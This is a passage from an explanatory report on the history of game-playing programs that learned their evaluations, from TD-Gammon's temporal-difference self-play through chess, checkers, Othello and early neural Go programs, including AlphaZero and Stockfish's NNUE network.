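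The network had four outputs, its estimates of the probabilities of a White win, a White gammon, a Black win and a Black gammon. If these are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, White can expect to gain

p₁ + 2p₂ − p₃ − 2p₄

points from the game. To choose a move, the program tried every legal one, ran each resulting position through the network, and picked the move with the best expected payoff for the side to play.

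Tesauro called this approach "knowledge-free", since none of the inputs measured anything strategic. But the encoding did help. It had separate inputs for one checker and two checkers, so one weight could lower the evaluation for a blot while another raised it for a held point. With a single input for the number of checkers on each point, the network would have needed hidden units to express that difference.

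### Learning from the next prediction

A game between competent players lasts 50 to 60 moves and produces one result, so a learning program has to work out which positions deserve the credit or blame. Arthur Samuel's checkers program dealt with this in the 1950s by comparing successive evaluations, and Sutton (1988) turned the idea into a general method, temporal-difference (TD) learning. Training moves each of the network's estimates toward its estimate one move later, because the later estimate usually rests on slightly more information. The last estimate moves toward the actual result.

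The version that Tesauro used, TD(λ), changes each weight w after every move by

Δw = α (Y[t+1] − Y[t]) Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y[k],

where the sum runs over all positions k from the first to the current one, t. Y[t] is the network's output for position t. The gradient ∇Y[k] is the rate at which the output for position k changes as w changes, and backpropagation supplies it. The constant α sets the size of the steps. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly an error also corrects the estimates for earlier positions. With λ = 0 only the latest estimate changes, and with λ = 1 the method amounts to training every position on the final result. When the game ends, the result z replaces Y[t+1]. Tesauro set α to 0.1 and λ to 0.7.

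To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose a game has only three positions and the network has one output (White's probability of winning) and one weight. The outputs are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65, the gradients are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30, and White wins, so z = 1. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the outputs stay fixed until the game ends.

| Update | Error | Weighted sum of gradients | Change in w |
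|---|---|---|---|
| After position 2 appears | 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.0010 |
| After position 3 appears | 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10 | 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.24 | 0.0024 |
| After White wins | 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 | 0.49 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.468 | 0.0164 |

The weight rises by about 0.02 in total, which raises the estimate for the third position from 0.65 to about 0.656. A single game should have only a small effect like this, because a lucky roll may have decided it.

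In self-play, the same network chose the moves for both sides, starting from random weights. Tesauro had little reason to expect this to work. Existing proofs that TD learning settles on the right answer covered only networks without hidden units, and only pure prediction. Here the network's predictions also determined the moves, so what it had to predict kept changing. He trained a network on the whole game mainly to have a baseline for more sensible schemes.

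The untrained networks won about 1% of their games against an ordinary commercial program, and their games against themselves could last several thousand moves. After a few thousand games, they had learned to hit blots, avoid leaving their own, and build points. They learned subtler ideas after tens of thousands of games.

Tesauro offered a rough explanation for these numbers. Each game's result supplies one bit of information, or two if it distinguishes gammons. A network with several thousand weights, each needing perhaps four to eight bits of precision, should therefore need tens of thousands of games. By this estimate, training time depends more on the size of the network than on the length of the game. Consistent with this, simplified endgames took about as many training games as the full game.

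### How strong it became

The ordinary commercial program was Gammontool, from Sun Microsystems. Human beginners won about 40% of their games against it, decent intermediate players 60% and experts 75%. The best self-taught network, with 40 hidden units and 200,000 games of practice, won 66.2%. The best network that had the same inputs but learned from people, using more than 15,000 expert positions, won 59.4%. The self-taught network finished exactly even over 10,000 games against Neurogammon, which had hand-made inputs and also learned from expert games.

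Tesauro gave two reasons why learning from self-play might work better than imitating experts. First, a fixed set of expert positions can teach a network only so much. In his experiments with simple endgames, expert-trained networks stopped improving beyond a certain size and began to fit the peculiarities of their examples, while self-taught networks kept improving as they grew. Second, a network can copy a style of play without learning to evaluate the positions it leads to. His expert-trained networks copied a blocking style but misjudged the complicated standoffs it produced, whereas a self-taught network trains on the positions that its own style produces.

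Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made inputs, which measured things like the strength of a blockade and the chance of being hit. According to the conference version of *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, a network with 80 hidden units and over 25,000 weights won 73% of its games against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon. Training took 300,000 games and more than a month on a workstation. Networks of this kind became TD-Gammon 1.0.

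Version 1.0 lost by 13 points over 51 games in late 1991 against three world-class players, Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis. Version 2.0, which had practised much longer and also considered the opponent's possible replies, lost by 7 points over 38 games in 1992. Version 2.1 lost to Robertie by one point over 40 games, and Robertie was behind until the last game. Luck with the dice can greatly affect the score over a few dozen games, so these scores alone do not prove that the program was nearly as good as its opponents. *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon* also reports Robertie's estimates of how many points per game various programs would lose to a world-class player. He based these on the quality of the programs' moves as well as their results.

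| Program | Expected loss per game (points) |
|---|---|
| Most commercial programs | well over 1 |
| Best earlier commercial program | 0.66 |
| BKG | 0.3–0.4 |
| TD-Gammon 1.0 | 0.2–0.25 |
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | a few hundredths |

The table helps to explain why backgammon had no false start. The hand-written programs were much weaker than the best humans, and faster computers helped them little because search required so much computation. TD-Gammon 1.0 was not much stronger than a program from the 1970s, but that was enough to make it the best in existence. A chess network of the same quality would have faced programs that grew stronger with every new generation of hardware.

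Boyan (1992), then a master's student at Cambridge, independently implemented the method and confirmed Tesauro's results. According to *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), TD-Gammon with a shallow search eventually surpassed the best human players, and at least two other neural programs seemed to have done the same.

### What it learned and what Tesauro built in

The full TD-Gammon combined a learned network with parts that were not learned. Tesauro supplied the rules, the board encoding and, from version 1.0, the expert inputs. From version 2.0, he also supplied a conventional two-move search. Players can offer to double the stakes during a game, but the network was not trained on this, so the program made doubling decisions by putting the network's estimates into a formula from the 1970s.

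TD-Gammon learned its weights by playing against itself, and those weights contained nearly all of its judgement. Even in the version without expert inputs, Tesauro could recognize some of what the hidden units had learned to measure. One responded mainly to who was ahead in the race, and another to Black's prospects for an attack. Game programmers had wanted programs to discover such features themselves since Samuel's time, when people had to write them.

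Some of the judgement was new to the experts too. For about thirty years, nearly all of them had played opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by slotting, which means moving a checker to an exposed but valuable point. TD-Gammon instead split the two checkers at the back. Tesauro tested the choice with a rollout, in which a program plays out each candidate position thousands of times with different dice. Splitting did better, tournament players tried it, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared. A network trained on expert games would not have learned to split, because nearly all the experts were slotting.

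TD-Gammon was weaker in technical positions, where a person can calculate the odds. The analyst Kit Woolsey thought its positional judgement was far better than his own, but he still claimed an advantage in this narrow area. He contrasted it with chess computers, which were tremendous at calculation but poor in vague positions. TD-Gammon's network supplied the good judgement that backgammon programs had lacked.

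### What larger networks gained

*Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* (Tesauro, 1998) gives the clearest measurements of the effect of size. Tesauro played each of the 1992 networks, which had no expert inputs, for 10,000 games against Pubeval, a publicly available program he had trained on expert preferences.

| Hidden units | Training games | Wins against Pubeval |
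|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 50.7% |
| 20 | 100,000 | 55.7% |
| 40 | 200,000 | 60.2% |

Each doubling of network size added about five percentage points, well beyond the margin of error for 10,000 games. By Tesauro's conversion, one percentage point in this test equals about 35 rating points on the scale used in human tournaments, so a doubling added roughly 160 to 175 rating points. The larger networks also had more practice, so the table shows the combined effect of size and training. The networks played the closing race themselves in these tests. When Pubeval's race player took over for both sides, the largest network scored 61.1%, so its poor racing had lowered its score by only about one percentage point.

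Training time rose with the square of the number of weights, since a larger network needed more games and more time for each game. The smallest network took a few hours to train and the largest took two weeks. The Cambridge speech group later faced the same scaling, since doubling both the network and the data required about four times the computing. In backgammon, though, networks small enough to train with the available computing already played better than every other program.

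### Why backgammon suited the method

Tesauro's 1995 article describes several properties of backgammon that might explain the result. The first is that dice force exploration, because they push play into unfamiliar positions whether or not the network would have chosen them. Without dice, a program that always plays the move it rates highest can end up repeating much the same game against itself, and may develop a terrible strategy that works only against itself. Researchers had already seen this happen in checkers and Go.

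Backgammon games also eventually end, even between two random players, because checkers move only forwards unless the opponent hits them. The learning program therefore receives a result. In a game that allowed endless cycles, two random players might never finish.

The values the network has to learn are also fairly smooth, which makes them easier to fit with a small network. Moving one checker usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, because the remaining dice rolls average out the consequences. In chess, by contrast, a position is either won, lost or drawn with perfect play on both sides, and moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss.

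Finally, a simple rule is enough to play backgammon decently. A linear evaluation function adds up a fixed value for each feature of the board, so a blot on a certain point always lowers the score by the same amount, wherever the other checkers are. Tesauro found that the networks learned such a function in the first few thousand games, and that it already played better than a typical human beginner. They learned the exceptions later. For example, holding the seven point is valuable early on because it blocks the opponent, but it becomes a liability once the player's other checkers have passed it. Because the early networks produced reasonable games, later training could refine sensible play.

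The network played well even though its estimates were often wrong by about 10 percentage points and the best move and the next best commonly differ by one point or less. Tesauro illustrated how this was possible with two imaginary networks that have to choose between moves A and B.

| Chance of winning | After move A | After move B | Better-looking move |
|---|---|---|---|
| In truth | 84.6% | 84.0% | A |
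| By the accurate network's estimate | 84.2% | 84.3% | B |
| By the inaccurate network's estimate | 71.9% | 62.1% | A |

A network whose predictions are far off can pick a better move than one whose predictions are almost perfect, because the choice depends only on how the moves compare. The legal moves from one position lead to very similar boards, so a network tends to misjudge them all in the same direction and by similar amounts. Much of the error then cancels when the program compares them. This cancellation helps less in a program that searches deeply, because it has to compare positions many moves apart, and the errors in those may differ.

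These explanations came after the success. In 1992 Tesauro had listed the dice among the difficulties, because noisy results would presumably make backgammon harder to learn than checkers. By 1995 the dice had become a main explanation for why backgammon was easier to learn. Both effects can be real, but nobody had a theory that could predict which would be larger in backgammon or any new game.

Tesauro warned that other games might lack these advantages. In chess and Go, he wrote, the value of a piece depends more on its relation to other pieces, so a linear function of the raw board might play worse than a beginner. Games without dice would also need some artificial source of variety. Others were already trying the method on chess, Go and Othello, and the early reports encouraged him. His 1995 article thus contained both the case for expecting more successes and a fairly specific list of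 what could prevent them.

### Did the learning method deserve the credit?

Pollack and Blair, two researchers at Brandeis University, thought that backgammon itself contributed more to TD-Gammon's success than the learning algorithm did. In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, they observed that the program had not led to comparable breakthroughs elsewhere and called temporal-difference learning "non-essential" to its success. They tested this by replacing temporal-difference learning with about the crudest learning procedure available.

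Their network had 20 hidden units and almost the same inputs as Tesauro's, plus one that showed whether the game had become a pure race. All 3,980 weights started at zero. In each round, the program made a challenger by adding small random numbers to the champion's weights, and the two played a few games, in pairs that used the same dice with the sides reversed. If the challenger won enough games, at first three out of four, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way toward the challenger's, which limited the damage when the challenger had won by luck. This method is a form of hill-climbing and uses neither gradients nor predictions.

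After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, and the best player from any run won about 45%. The first success depended partly on a well-chosen schedule for making the challenge harder. Only one of ten further runs with the same schedule produced a competitive player. All ten runs produced one when Pollack and Blair instead made the challenge harder whenever challengers were succeeding often enough.

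*Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) gives evidence about why self-play helped. Pollack and Blair trained networks against fixed opponents taken from the early, middle and late stages of their first run. A network soon had little left to learn from a weak opponent, and it lost to a strong one so often that learning was slow to begin. Self-play did better than all three because the opponent improved along with the learner, which kept the chance of winning near 50%.

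Pollack and Blair argued that dice alone don't explain why backgammon suited this kind of learning, since Monopoly has dice too and an early lead there tends to grow. They took positions from their own network's games and played each one out 200 times. As long as the two sides could still hit each other, the chance of winning mostly stayed between about 15% and 85%, so almost every move had consequences a program could learn from. Frequent reversals also made it harder for self-play to settle into what they called a mediocre stable state, such as two copies of a program steering for a draw every time.

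Pollack and Blair believed that their players were about as good as Tesauro's 1992 networks. They could not compare the two directly because they could not get Gammontool or Neurogammon, and Tesauro had not yet tested those networks against Pubeval. In his 1998 reply, Tesauro reported that his network with 20 hidden units won 55.7% against Pubeval under their exact test conditions, even though it had learned to play for gammons and the test counted only wins. He put the difference at 400 to 550 rating points, roughly the gap between an average player and a world-class one. Even his network with 10 hidden units did better than their best player.

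Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had found only a linear player. Pubeval consists of two linear functions, one for races and one for everything else, so a network that had learned anything useful beyond a linear rule should have been able to beat it. Tesauro repeated the experiment and reached 41% against Pubeval. When progress stopped, his network's weights were still very small. For a small input x, a hidden unit's output, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is almost exactly the line 1/2 + x/4. At x = 0.1, the output is 0.52498 and the line gives 0.52500. Hidden units that stay in this range add almost nothing to a linear function.

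Tesauro was clearly right about playing strength, and Pollack and Blair had already softened their claim in the 1998 paper, writing that his method provided "some advantage". The size of the gap is not surprising, because hill-climbing uses a whole match to test one random change to all 3,980 weights together, whereas TD learning calculates a separate correction for each weight after every move. The linear explanation is less secure. Tesauro offered it as a working hypothesis, and the only direct evidence was the small weights in his own rerun. Hill-climbing's weaker result also does not set a limit on evolutionary methods in general, since the best program in *GP-Gammon*, a 2005 study that evolved whole programs instead of network weights, won 58% of 1,000 games against Pubeval.

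In Pollack and Blair's experiment, a method with almost no learning power, starting from zero, became a passable backgammon player. Learning backgammon through self-play must therefore be an unusually forgiving problem, and success at it is weaker evidence for an algorithm than it looks. Pollack and Blair recommended running the weakest possible method on the same task before crediting the strong one. Anyone who had done that in 1992 would have had more modest hopes for chess.

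It is harder to say which property of the game mattered most. Matthews (2006) found that training networks with TD learning worked for backgammon, its shorter variant hypergammon, pachisi and Parcheesi, which suggests that the method suits a whole family of games. But all four are dice races in which a player can send an opponent's piece back, so they share the forced exploration, the guaranteed ending and the sudden reversals. The results therefore don't show which of these properties made the method work.

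## Why did the same recipe fall short in chess, checkers and Othello?

TD-Gammon trained a neural network by TD learning on games against itself. Researchers soon tried all or part of this recipe on games without dice. *online papers*, an annotated bibliography of game-learning research from around 2000, lists an Othello network that learned by TD self-play and a set of checkers networks that Chellapilla and Fogel evolved. Both projects reached only intermediate strength. In chess, the best-documented attempt lost most of its games to a free program.

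The conventional programs for these games were already very strong. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, writes that programs had overtaken the best people at checkers and Othello, and that chess programs were about level with the world champion. Much of these programs' strength came from deep search, which had been of little use in backgammon.

### Search depth and the cost of evaluation

Chess programs of the 1990s looked ahead using a method called minimax. The program tries its legal moves, the replies to them, and so on to a certain depth. It scores the final positions with its evaluation function, then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best option. Suppose the replies to move A lead to scores of +3 and −5, and the replies to move B lead to 0 and +1. The opponent would answer A with the −5 reply and B with the 0 reply, so the program plays B.

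The program can skip much of this work. Once it knows that B is worth 0, it can reject A as soon as it finds the −5 reply, without checking A's other replies. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, never changes the result. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, and *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015) explains that pruning can at best reduce the effective number to its square root, about six. Each extra ply (one move by one side) then multiplies the work by about six.

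The evaluation function was usually linear:

v(s) = Σ_i w_i φ_i(s).

Each φ_i is a feature of position s, such as the number of White's bishops or whether a rook stands on an open file, and w_i is its weight. Experts chose the features and largely tuned the weights by hand. Such a function can leave out most tactics because the program finds them by searching ahead. If a knight attacks the king and queen at once, a search of a few plies will show that the queen is lost. Programs also played out any pending captures before they evaluated a position, because a count of the pieces halfway through an exchange is misleading.

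If a better evaluation function takes longer to compute, the program can examine fewer positions in the same time. A program that becomes c times slower loses about log c / log 6 plies of depth, so a hundredfold slowdown loses about 2.6 plies. Real programs use further shortcuts that make the work grow more slowly with depth, so they lose even more plies from the same slowdown.

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, took the fast approach to an extreme. It searched about 200 million positions per second on special chips, whereas Lai estimates that Kasparov considered no more than three to five.

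### NeuroChess

Thrun's *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* (1995) describes NeuroChess, a program meant to repeat Tesauro's success with TD-Gammon. Earlier attempts, including one that used a system much like TD-Gammon to learn whole games of chess, had played worse than GNU-Chess, a free program that researchers often used as a benchmark.

NeuroChess evaluated positions with a network of 175 inputs and up to 80 hidden units. Its TD rule moved the evaluation of each position toward 0.98 times the evaluation two plies later, and the final evaluation toward 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Thrun found that learning failed completely without the factor of 0.98. A network could also satisfy the rule almost everywhere by giving every position a value of zero, since only the final positions contradict it, so he made the corrections for final positions 20 times as strong.

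Thrun trained NeuroChess on hand-designed features rather than the raw board because the value of a chess position changes abruptly from move to move. Hans Berliner, who had written the backgammon program BKG, provided the features.

Thrun also tried to get more out of each example. A network has to see many knight forks before it can work out from the results that the queen's position matters and the number of weak pawns does not. He therefore trained a second network on 120,000 expert games to predict the board's features two plies ahead. With this model M, the program could estimate how a small change in each feature should affect the evaluation V. By the chain rule, the target slope is

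0.98 · ∂V(s_{t+2})/∂s_{t+2} · ∂M(s_t)/∂s_t,

where s_t is the position at ply t. The evaluation network learned to match these slopes as well as the target values.

Training ran on up to 20 workstations for two days to two weeks. The table shows how many of 2,400 games the program won during training, with and without the chess model. GNU-Chess and NeuroChess used the same search routine.

| GNU-Chess's depth | NeuroChess's depth | Wins without the model | Wins with the model |
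|---|---|---|---|
| 2 plies | 2 plies | 239 (10%) | 316 (13%) |
| 4 plies | 2 plies | 3 (0.1%) | 11 (0.5%) |

The totals include games from early in training, when the network had learned very little, so the finished network was better than 13% suggests. The result was still poor, because the test was fairly generous. In these runs the network used GNU-Chess's own features as inputs and searched equally far ahead, but it combined those features less well than the hand-tuned function did.

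The first row of the table also doesn't account for computing time. Thrun reports that a large network took about a hundred times as long to compute as an optimized linear evaluation function like GNU-Chess's. Given equal time, GNU-Chess could have searched two or three plies deeper, so the second row is closer to what would have happened in a real game.

NeuroChess learned to protect its pieces and king and to trade sensibly, but its openings were terrible. In one published game it moved its queen to the centre of the board within the first three moves. Thrun traced this to the expert games used in training. Grandmasters move the queen to the centre only when it is safe there, so in their games a central queen is correlated with winning, and the network learned to favour putting it there. More self-play corrected this but made training drastically slower, because the program had to search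 before every move. TD-Gammon, which looked only one move ahead, could play hundreds of thousands of training games.

Thrun thought that excellent play would need far more training than he could carry out, especially for a program that learned mainly from the results of games. He also worried that each TD step loses information, since the features did not fully describe the board and the network could not give every combination of features its own value. He doubted that such a method would ever learn good openings. He was more hopeful about the computation needed to evaluate positions, and suggested that special chips for neural networks might solve that problem.

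### KnightCap

In *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000) kept TD learning but gave up the neural network. They argued that a neural network took too much computation to serve as the evaluation function in a program that had to search deeply. Their program, KnightCap, used a linear function instead. They repeatedly call it linear, although Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe it as a neural network in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. KnightCap was therefore a test of whether TD learning could set the weights of a conventional chess program, a much easier task than the one Thrun had attempted.

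Their method, TDLeaf, adapts TD learning to programs that search. Suppose White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take White's queen in return. White is a queen ahead on the board, but the program does not act on its evaluation of that position. It acts on the score of a position several plies later, after the recapture. Programmers call the best line of play that the search finds the principal variation, and the position at the end of it is the leaf. If l_t is the leaf that the search finds at move t, and J is the evaluation function, then TDLeaf's error is

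d_t = J(l_{t+1}) − J(l_t).

The rest works as in TD-Gammon, with leaves in place of the positions on the board. Because J is linear, a weight changes only if its feature is present in the leaf. For instance, the penalty for doubled pawns stays the same if the leaf has none.

The evaluation can also jump because the opponent has blundered, and a program that learned from such jumps would come to rate positions as if the opponent would blunder. KnightCap therefore learned from an improvement in its position only if it had predicted the opponent's move.

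For the main experiment, Baxter and his colleagues gave each kind of piece a standard value (1 for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen) and set all other weights to zero. The program then played fast games against people and other programs on an internet chess server. After 25 games without learning, its rating was 1650, about that of an average club player. After 308 games with learning, over three days, it was 2150, comparable to a human master. (On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about three points out of four.) *TDLeaf(λ)*, a shorter account by Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, gives the final rating as 2110, which is within the margin of error.

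Two further experiments show how much this depended on the starting weights and the choice of opponents. When every weight started at the value of a pawn, so that even a queen counted as one pawn, the program's rating rose only from about 1250 to 1550 in more than 1,000 games. When it started with the standard piece values but learned from 600 games against itself, it scored just 11% against the version that had learned online.

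Baxter and colleagues gave several reasons why KnightCap learned better online than by playing itself. Without dice, its games against itself lacked variety, while a stronger opponent kept steering the game into positions that the program misjudged. People on the server also preferred opponents of their own strength, so KnightCap met better players as it improved.

KnightCap's self-play experiment was very short, though. Even TD-Gammon's small networks had needed tens of thousands of games. Silver and colleagues describe a later chess program, Meep, that learned a linear function through self-play from random weights and then won 13 of 15 games against international masters. KnightCap learned faster from good opponents, but Meep shows that self-play could also work in chess.

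Most of the 500-point rise came from learning what the programmers already knew, since the learned weights were only 50 to 100 points better than a set they had written by hand. The practical benefit was that they could add features freely and let the program set the weights. KnightCap eventually had 1,468 features with separate weights for four stages of the game, or 5,872 weights in all.

With these, KnightCap easily beat Crafty, the best public-domain chess program, when both searched to the same depth. But it was about ten times slower, and faster programs that searched more deeply "routinely" crushed it. Baxter and colleagues doubted that a better evaluation function could fix this, since it would have to recognize tactics without looking ahead. They saw far more potential in a program that could learn which moves were worth searching.

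### Learned weights at the top of checkers and Othello

KnightCap never rivaled the best chess programs, but learning did work at the highest level in checkers and Othello. The developers of Chinook, which held the man-machine world title in checkers, had tuned its weights by hand over five years. Schaeffer, Hlynka and Jussila (2001), in *Temporal Difference Learning Applied to a High-Performance Game-Playing Program*, found that weights set by TD learning could compete with the hand-tuned ones. Many game programmers had doubted that this was possible. People still designed the features and the search, but setting the weights, the most tedious part of the work, no longer required an expert.

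Learning went further in Othello. *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* (Buro, 1995) used statistical methods to set the feature weights of a world-class Othello program. *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000) describes how Buro's program Logistello later replaced most of the features with small patterns of squares.

Each square in Othello is empty or holds a black or white disc, so a line of eight squares has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible arrangements. Logistello stored a weight for each arrangement in a table. It had similar tables for other lines, edges and corners, with separate versions for 13 stages of the game. To evaluate a position, it looked up the weight of the current arrangement in each place and added up 47 numbers.

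Buro fitted the program's weights, about 1.2 million in all, to several million positions from games it had played against itself. For each position, he had either the true value with best play or an approximation of it, and he used ordinary linear regression to find the weights that minimized the total squared error.

An earlier version of Logistello estimated the value of each arrangement separately, which ignores that some arrangements tend to occur together. Fitting all the weights at once, with the same patterns and training positions, improved the program about as much as searching two plies deeper or running on a computer ten times as fast. In August 1997 Logistello, running on an ordinary PC, beat the human world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0.

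By this report's definition, Logistello was a learned method that won without a false start. Buro chose the patterns after many experiments, but the program's evaluations came from the fitted weights. He noted that these weights captured much more than the few concepts he had designed the patterns to approximate. The program could represent complicated relations between squares, as a large network can, but this required more memory instead of more computing time. It evaluated about 160,000 positions per second.

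Buro proposed trying the same approach in chess and Go. A similar approach succeeded in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Silver and colleagues report that Kaneko and Hoki fitted a function with a million features to the moves of human experts, and that their related work contributed to the program that won the 2013 world computer championship. So in the 1990s and 2000s learning was already a good way to set weights, even very many of them, but discovering the features with a neural network was still too slow to be worthwhile.

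### How neural networks finally won at chess

Lai's Giraffe, a master's project at Imperial College London, was partly meant to repeat the KnightCap experiment with a modern network. Lai used TDLeaf to train a network with two hidden layers and 363 inputs, mostly the pieces' coordinates, how far they could move and which pieces attacked or defended each square. Many inputs were simple facts about the board, so the network had to learn concepts such as king safety itself.

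In Lai's tests, the resulting evaluation function was comparable to those of the best chess programs, which contained thousands of lines of expert rules. Giraffe as a whole played at about the level of an international master, in the top 2.2% of rated tournament players. The leading programs were still far stronger, and by then could beat any human while running on a smartphone. A second network helped guide the search by estimating which moves were likely to be best, and its top three included the move that turned out to be best 70% of the time.

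AlphaZero, from DeepMind, took the idea of selective search much further. Its network gives two outputs for a position: v, the expected result, and p, a probability for each possible move. To choose a move, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows its tree one line at a time instead of searching everything to a certain depth. At each step down the tree it favours moves that have a high p, have scored well so far or have had few visits. Self-play then trains the network to minimize

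(z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls v toward the final result z, which corresponds to TD learning with λ = 1. The second pulls the move probabilities p_a toward π_a, the share of the search's visits that went to each move a. The third keeps the network's weights θ from growing too large.

In the 2017 match, AlphaZero evaluated about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the rest. KnightCap's builders had been right that the greater potential lay in choosing which lines to examine. Relative to its opponent's evaluation function, AlphaZero's network was far slower than anything Thrun had used, but it guided the search so well that AlphaZero could win while examining nearly 900 times fewer positions.

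Silver and colleagues add that Monte Carlo tree search is less affected by a network's errors than minimax is. Suppose 30 positions are all worth exactly zero, and the network's estimates of them are off by random amounts, typically about 0.1. The average of the estimates will be within about 0.02 of zero, but a player who picks the highest estimate will usually pick one near 0.2, because that position is the most overrated. Minimax makes choices like this throughout the tree, so it tends to carry the largest errors to the top, whereas AlphaZero averages over the positions in each branch.

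The special chips that Thrun had hoped for had also arrived. AlphaZero played on four of Google's TPUs, processors built for neural networks, and its training used 5,000 more to generate 44 million games in nine hours. Its search examined 800 lines for each move in those games. If a game lasts about 80 moves, counting both sides, the total is nearly three trillion evaluations. With so much practice, AlphaZero did not need hand-made features. Its inputs were the positions of the pieces over the last eight moves and a few facts that the rules require, such as the right to castle. Two years earlier, Lai had argued that a plain map of which piece stands on which square was unlikely to work well.

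AlphaZero and Stockfish ran on such different hardware that their match does not show which was better for the same money. AlphaZero also used TPUs, which most chess players do not own. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers adopted a solution from shogi that works on ordinary processors.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains the idea behind NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network". A chess move changes very little on the board, so most of the network's first layer stays the same. Suppose a knight moves from g1 to f3. For each unit in the first layer, the program takes its stored sum, subtracts the weight for a knight on g1 and adds the weight for a knight on f3. Only the much smaller later layers need a full calculation. The developers trained the network on millions of positions, each evaluated by a search of moderate depth.

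The search itself was still alpha-beta, so a network could succeed with minimax if it was accurate and fast enough, and averaging cannot have been essential. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the network roughly halved Stockfish's search speed. The table applies the earlier rule of thumb, a factor of six per ply, to this slowdown and the two from the 1990s.

| Program | Compared with | Times slower | Depth lost (plies) |
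|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroChess | GNU-Chess's linear evaluation | about 100 | 2.6 |
| KnightCap | Crafty | about 10 | 1.3 |
| Stockfish with NNUE | Stockfish without it | about 2 | 0.4 |

The new evaluation function only had to add more strength than about half a ply of search, and it added much more. In a test of 60,000 fast games against the version with the hand-written function, Stockfish with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 rating points. With more time and eight processor threads per program, the gain was 89 points. According to Stockfish's release notes, version 12, the first to include the network, won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 11.

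Stockfish kept both its hand-written evaluation function and its neural network for three years. The developers removed the hand-written function in August 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the project's documentation as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.

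## What kept neural Go programs weak for twenty years?

Neural networks had much weaker rivals in Go than in chess, checkers and Othello, where they faced programs that played about as well as the best people. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* (Müller, 2001) describes a game that Martin Müller, a strong amateur, played in August 1998 against The Many Faces of Go, one of the best programs in the world. Müller let the program place 29 stones before his first move and still won by six points. A few months later, Many Faces won that year's Ing Cup, an international tournament for Go programs. Yet learned methods did not overtake other Go programs until 2016.

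In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, or a 9×9 grid for beginners. Stones never move. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

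Amateur Go players start at around 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu, then move up from 1 dan to 6 or 7 dan, the level of the best amateurs. Professionals have a separate dan scale. One amateur grade is worth about one handicap stone, so a 3-dan player gives a 2-kyu player four stones. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, uses handicap games to grade the programs. At the end of 1997, the leading program, Handtalk, received 11 stones from each of three trainee professionals and won two of the three games. If the trainees are counted as 6 dan, this result puts Handtalk at about 6 kyu.

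### Why the chess approach failed

A Go position has about 200 legal moves on average, and a chess position has 35. Even with perfect alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply in Go multiplies the work by about 14, the square root of 200. A program that examined a million positions could then look about five plies ahead in Go, compared with nearly eight in chess. The shallower search was a serious weakness, but it does not explain how a program could lose with a 29-stone head start.

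The greater difficulty was judging the positions at the end of the search. A chess program can get a useful first estimate by counting pieces, but counting stones is a poor guide to who is ahead in Go, since a large group may already be doomed. A group's fate can also depend on stones far away. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, leaving it with one or two liberties after every move. The chase can last 60 moves. If the fleeing player has a stone anywhere in the path of the chase, the group escapes. Otherwise, it dies.

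Bouzy and Cazenave (2001), in *Computer Go*, compare the sizes of the games to show that evaluation was the main obstacle. Go on a 9×9 board has fewer positions than chess (about 10⁴⁰ versus 10⁵⁰), yet programs were still weak at it after Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov. Bouzy and Cazenave reject the explanation that programmers had just put less work into 9×9 Go.

The hand-built programs dealt with evaluation by adding knowledge. *Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go* (Fotland, 1993) describes a program of about 30,000 lines that Fotland wrote in his spare time over ten years. The program worked out which stones connected, how many eyes each group could make and which player influenced each empty area. It used about 200 rules to suggest moves, along with hundreds of local patterns and a library of over 36,000 standard corner moves. The analysis was so slow that Many Faces examined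 fewer than 100 positions per move, while a chess program on a personal computer examined 100,000. Many Faces had an American grade of 13 kyu.

Fotland also tried to collect knowledge automatically. His program replayed professional games, and whenever it had not considered the professional's move, it saved the surrounding 8×8 area as a new pattern. This helped much less than he had hoped, because many of the moves belonged to fights that extended beyond the pattern or depended on reading far ahead.

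### The 1994 network

In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* (1994), Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski began by copying TD-Gammon. Their network had an input for each point of a 9×9 board, 40 hidden units and a single output that predicted the final margin. It learned by playing itself, with some randomness in its choice of moves to replace the dice. After 659,000 games it could barely beat Wally, a weak free program.

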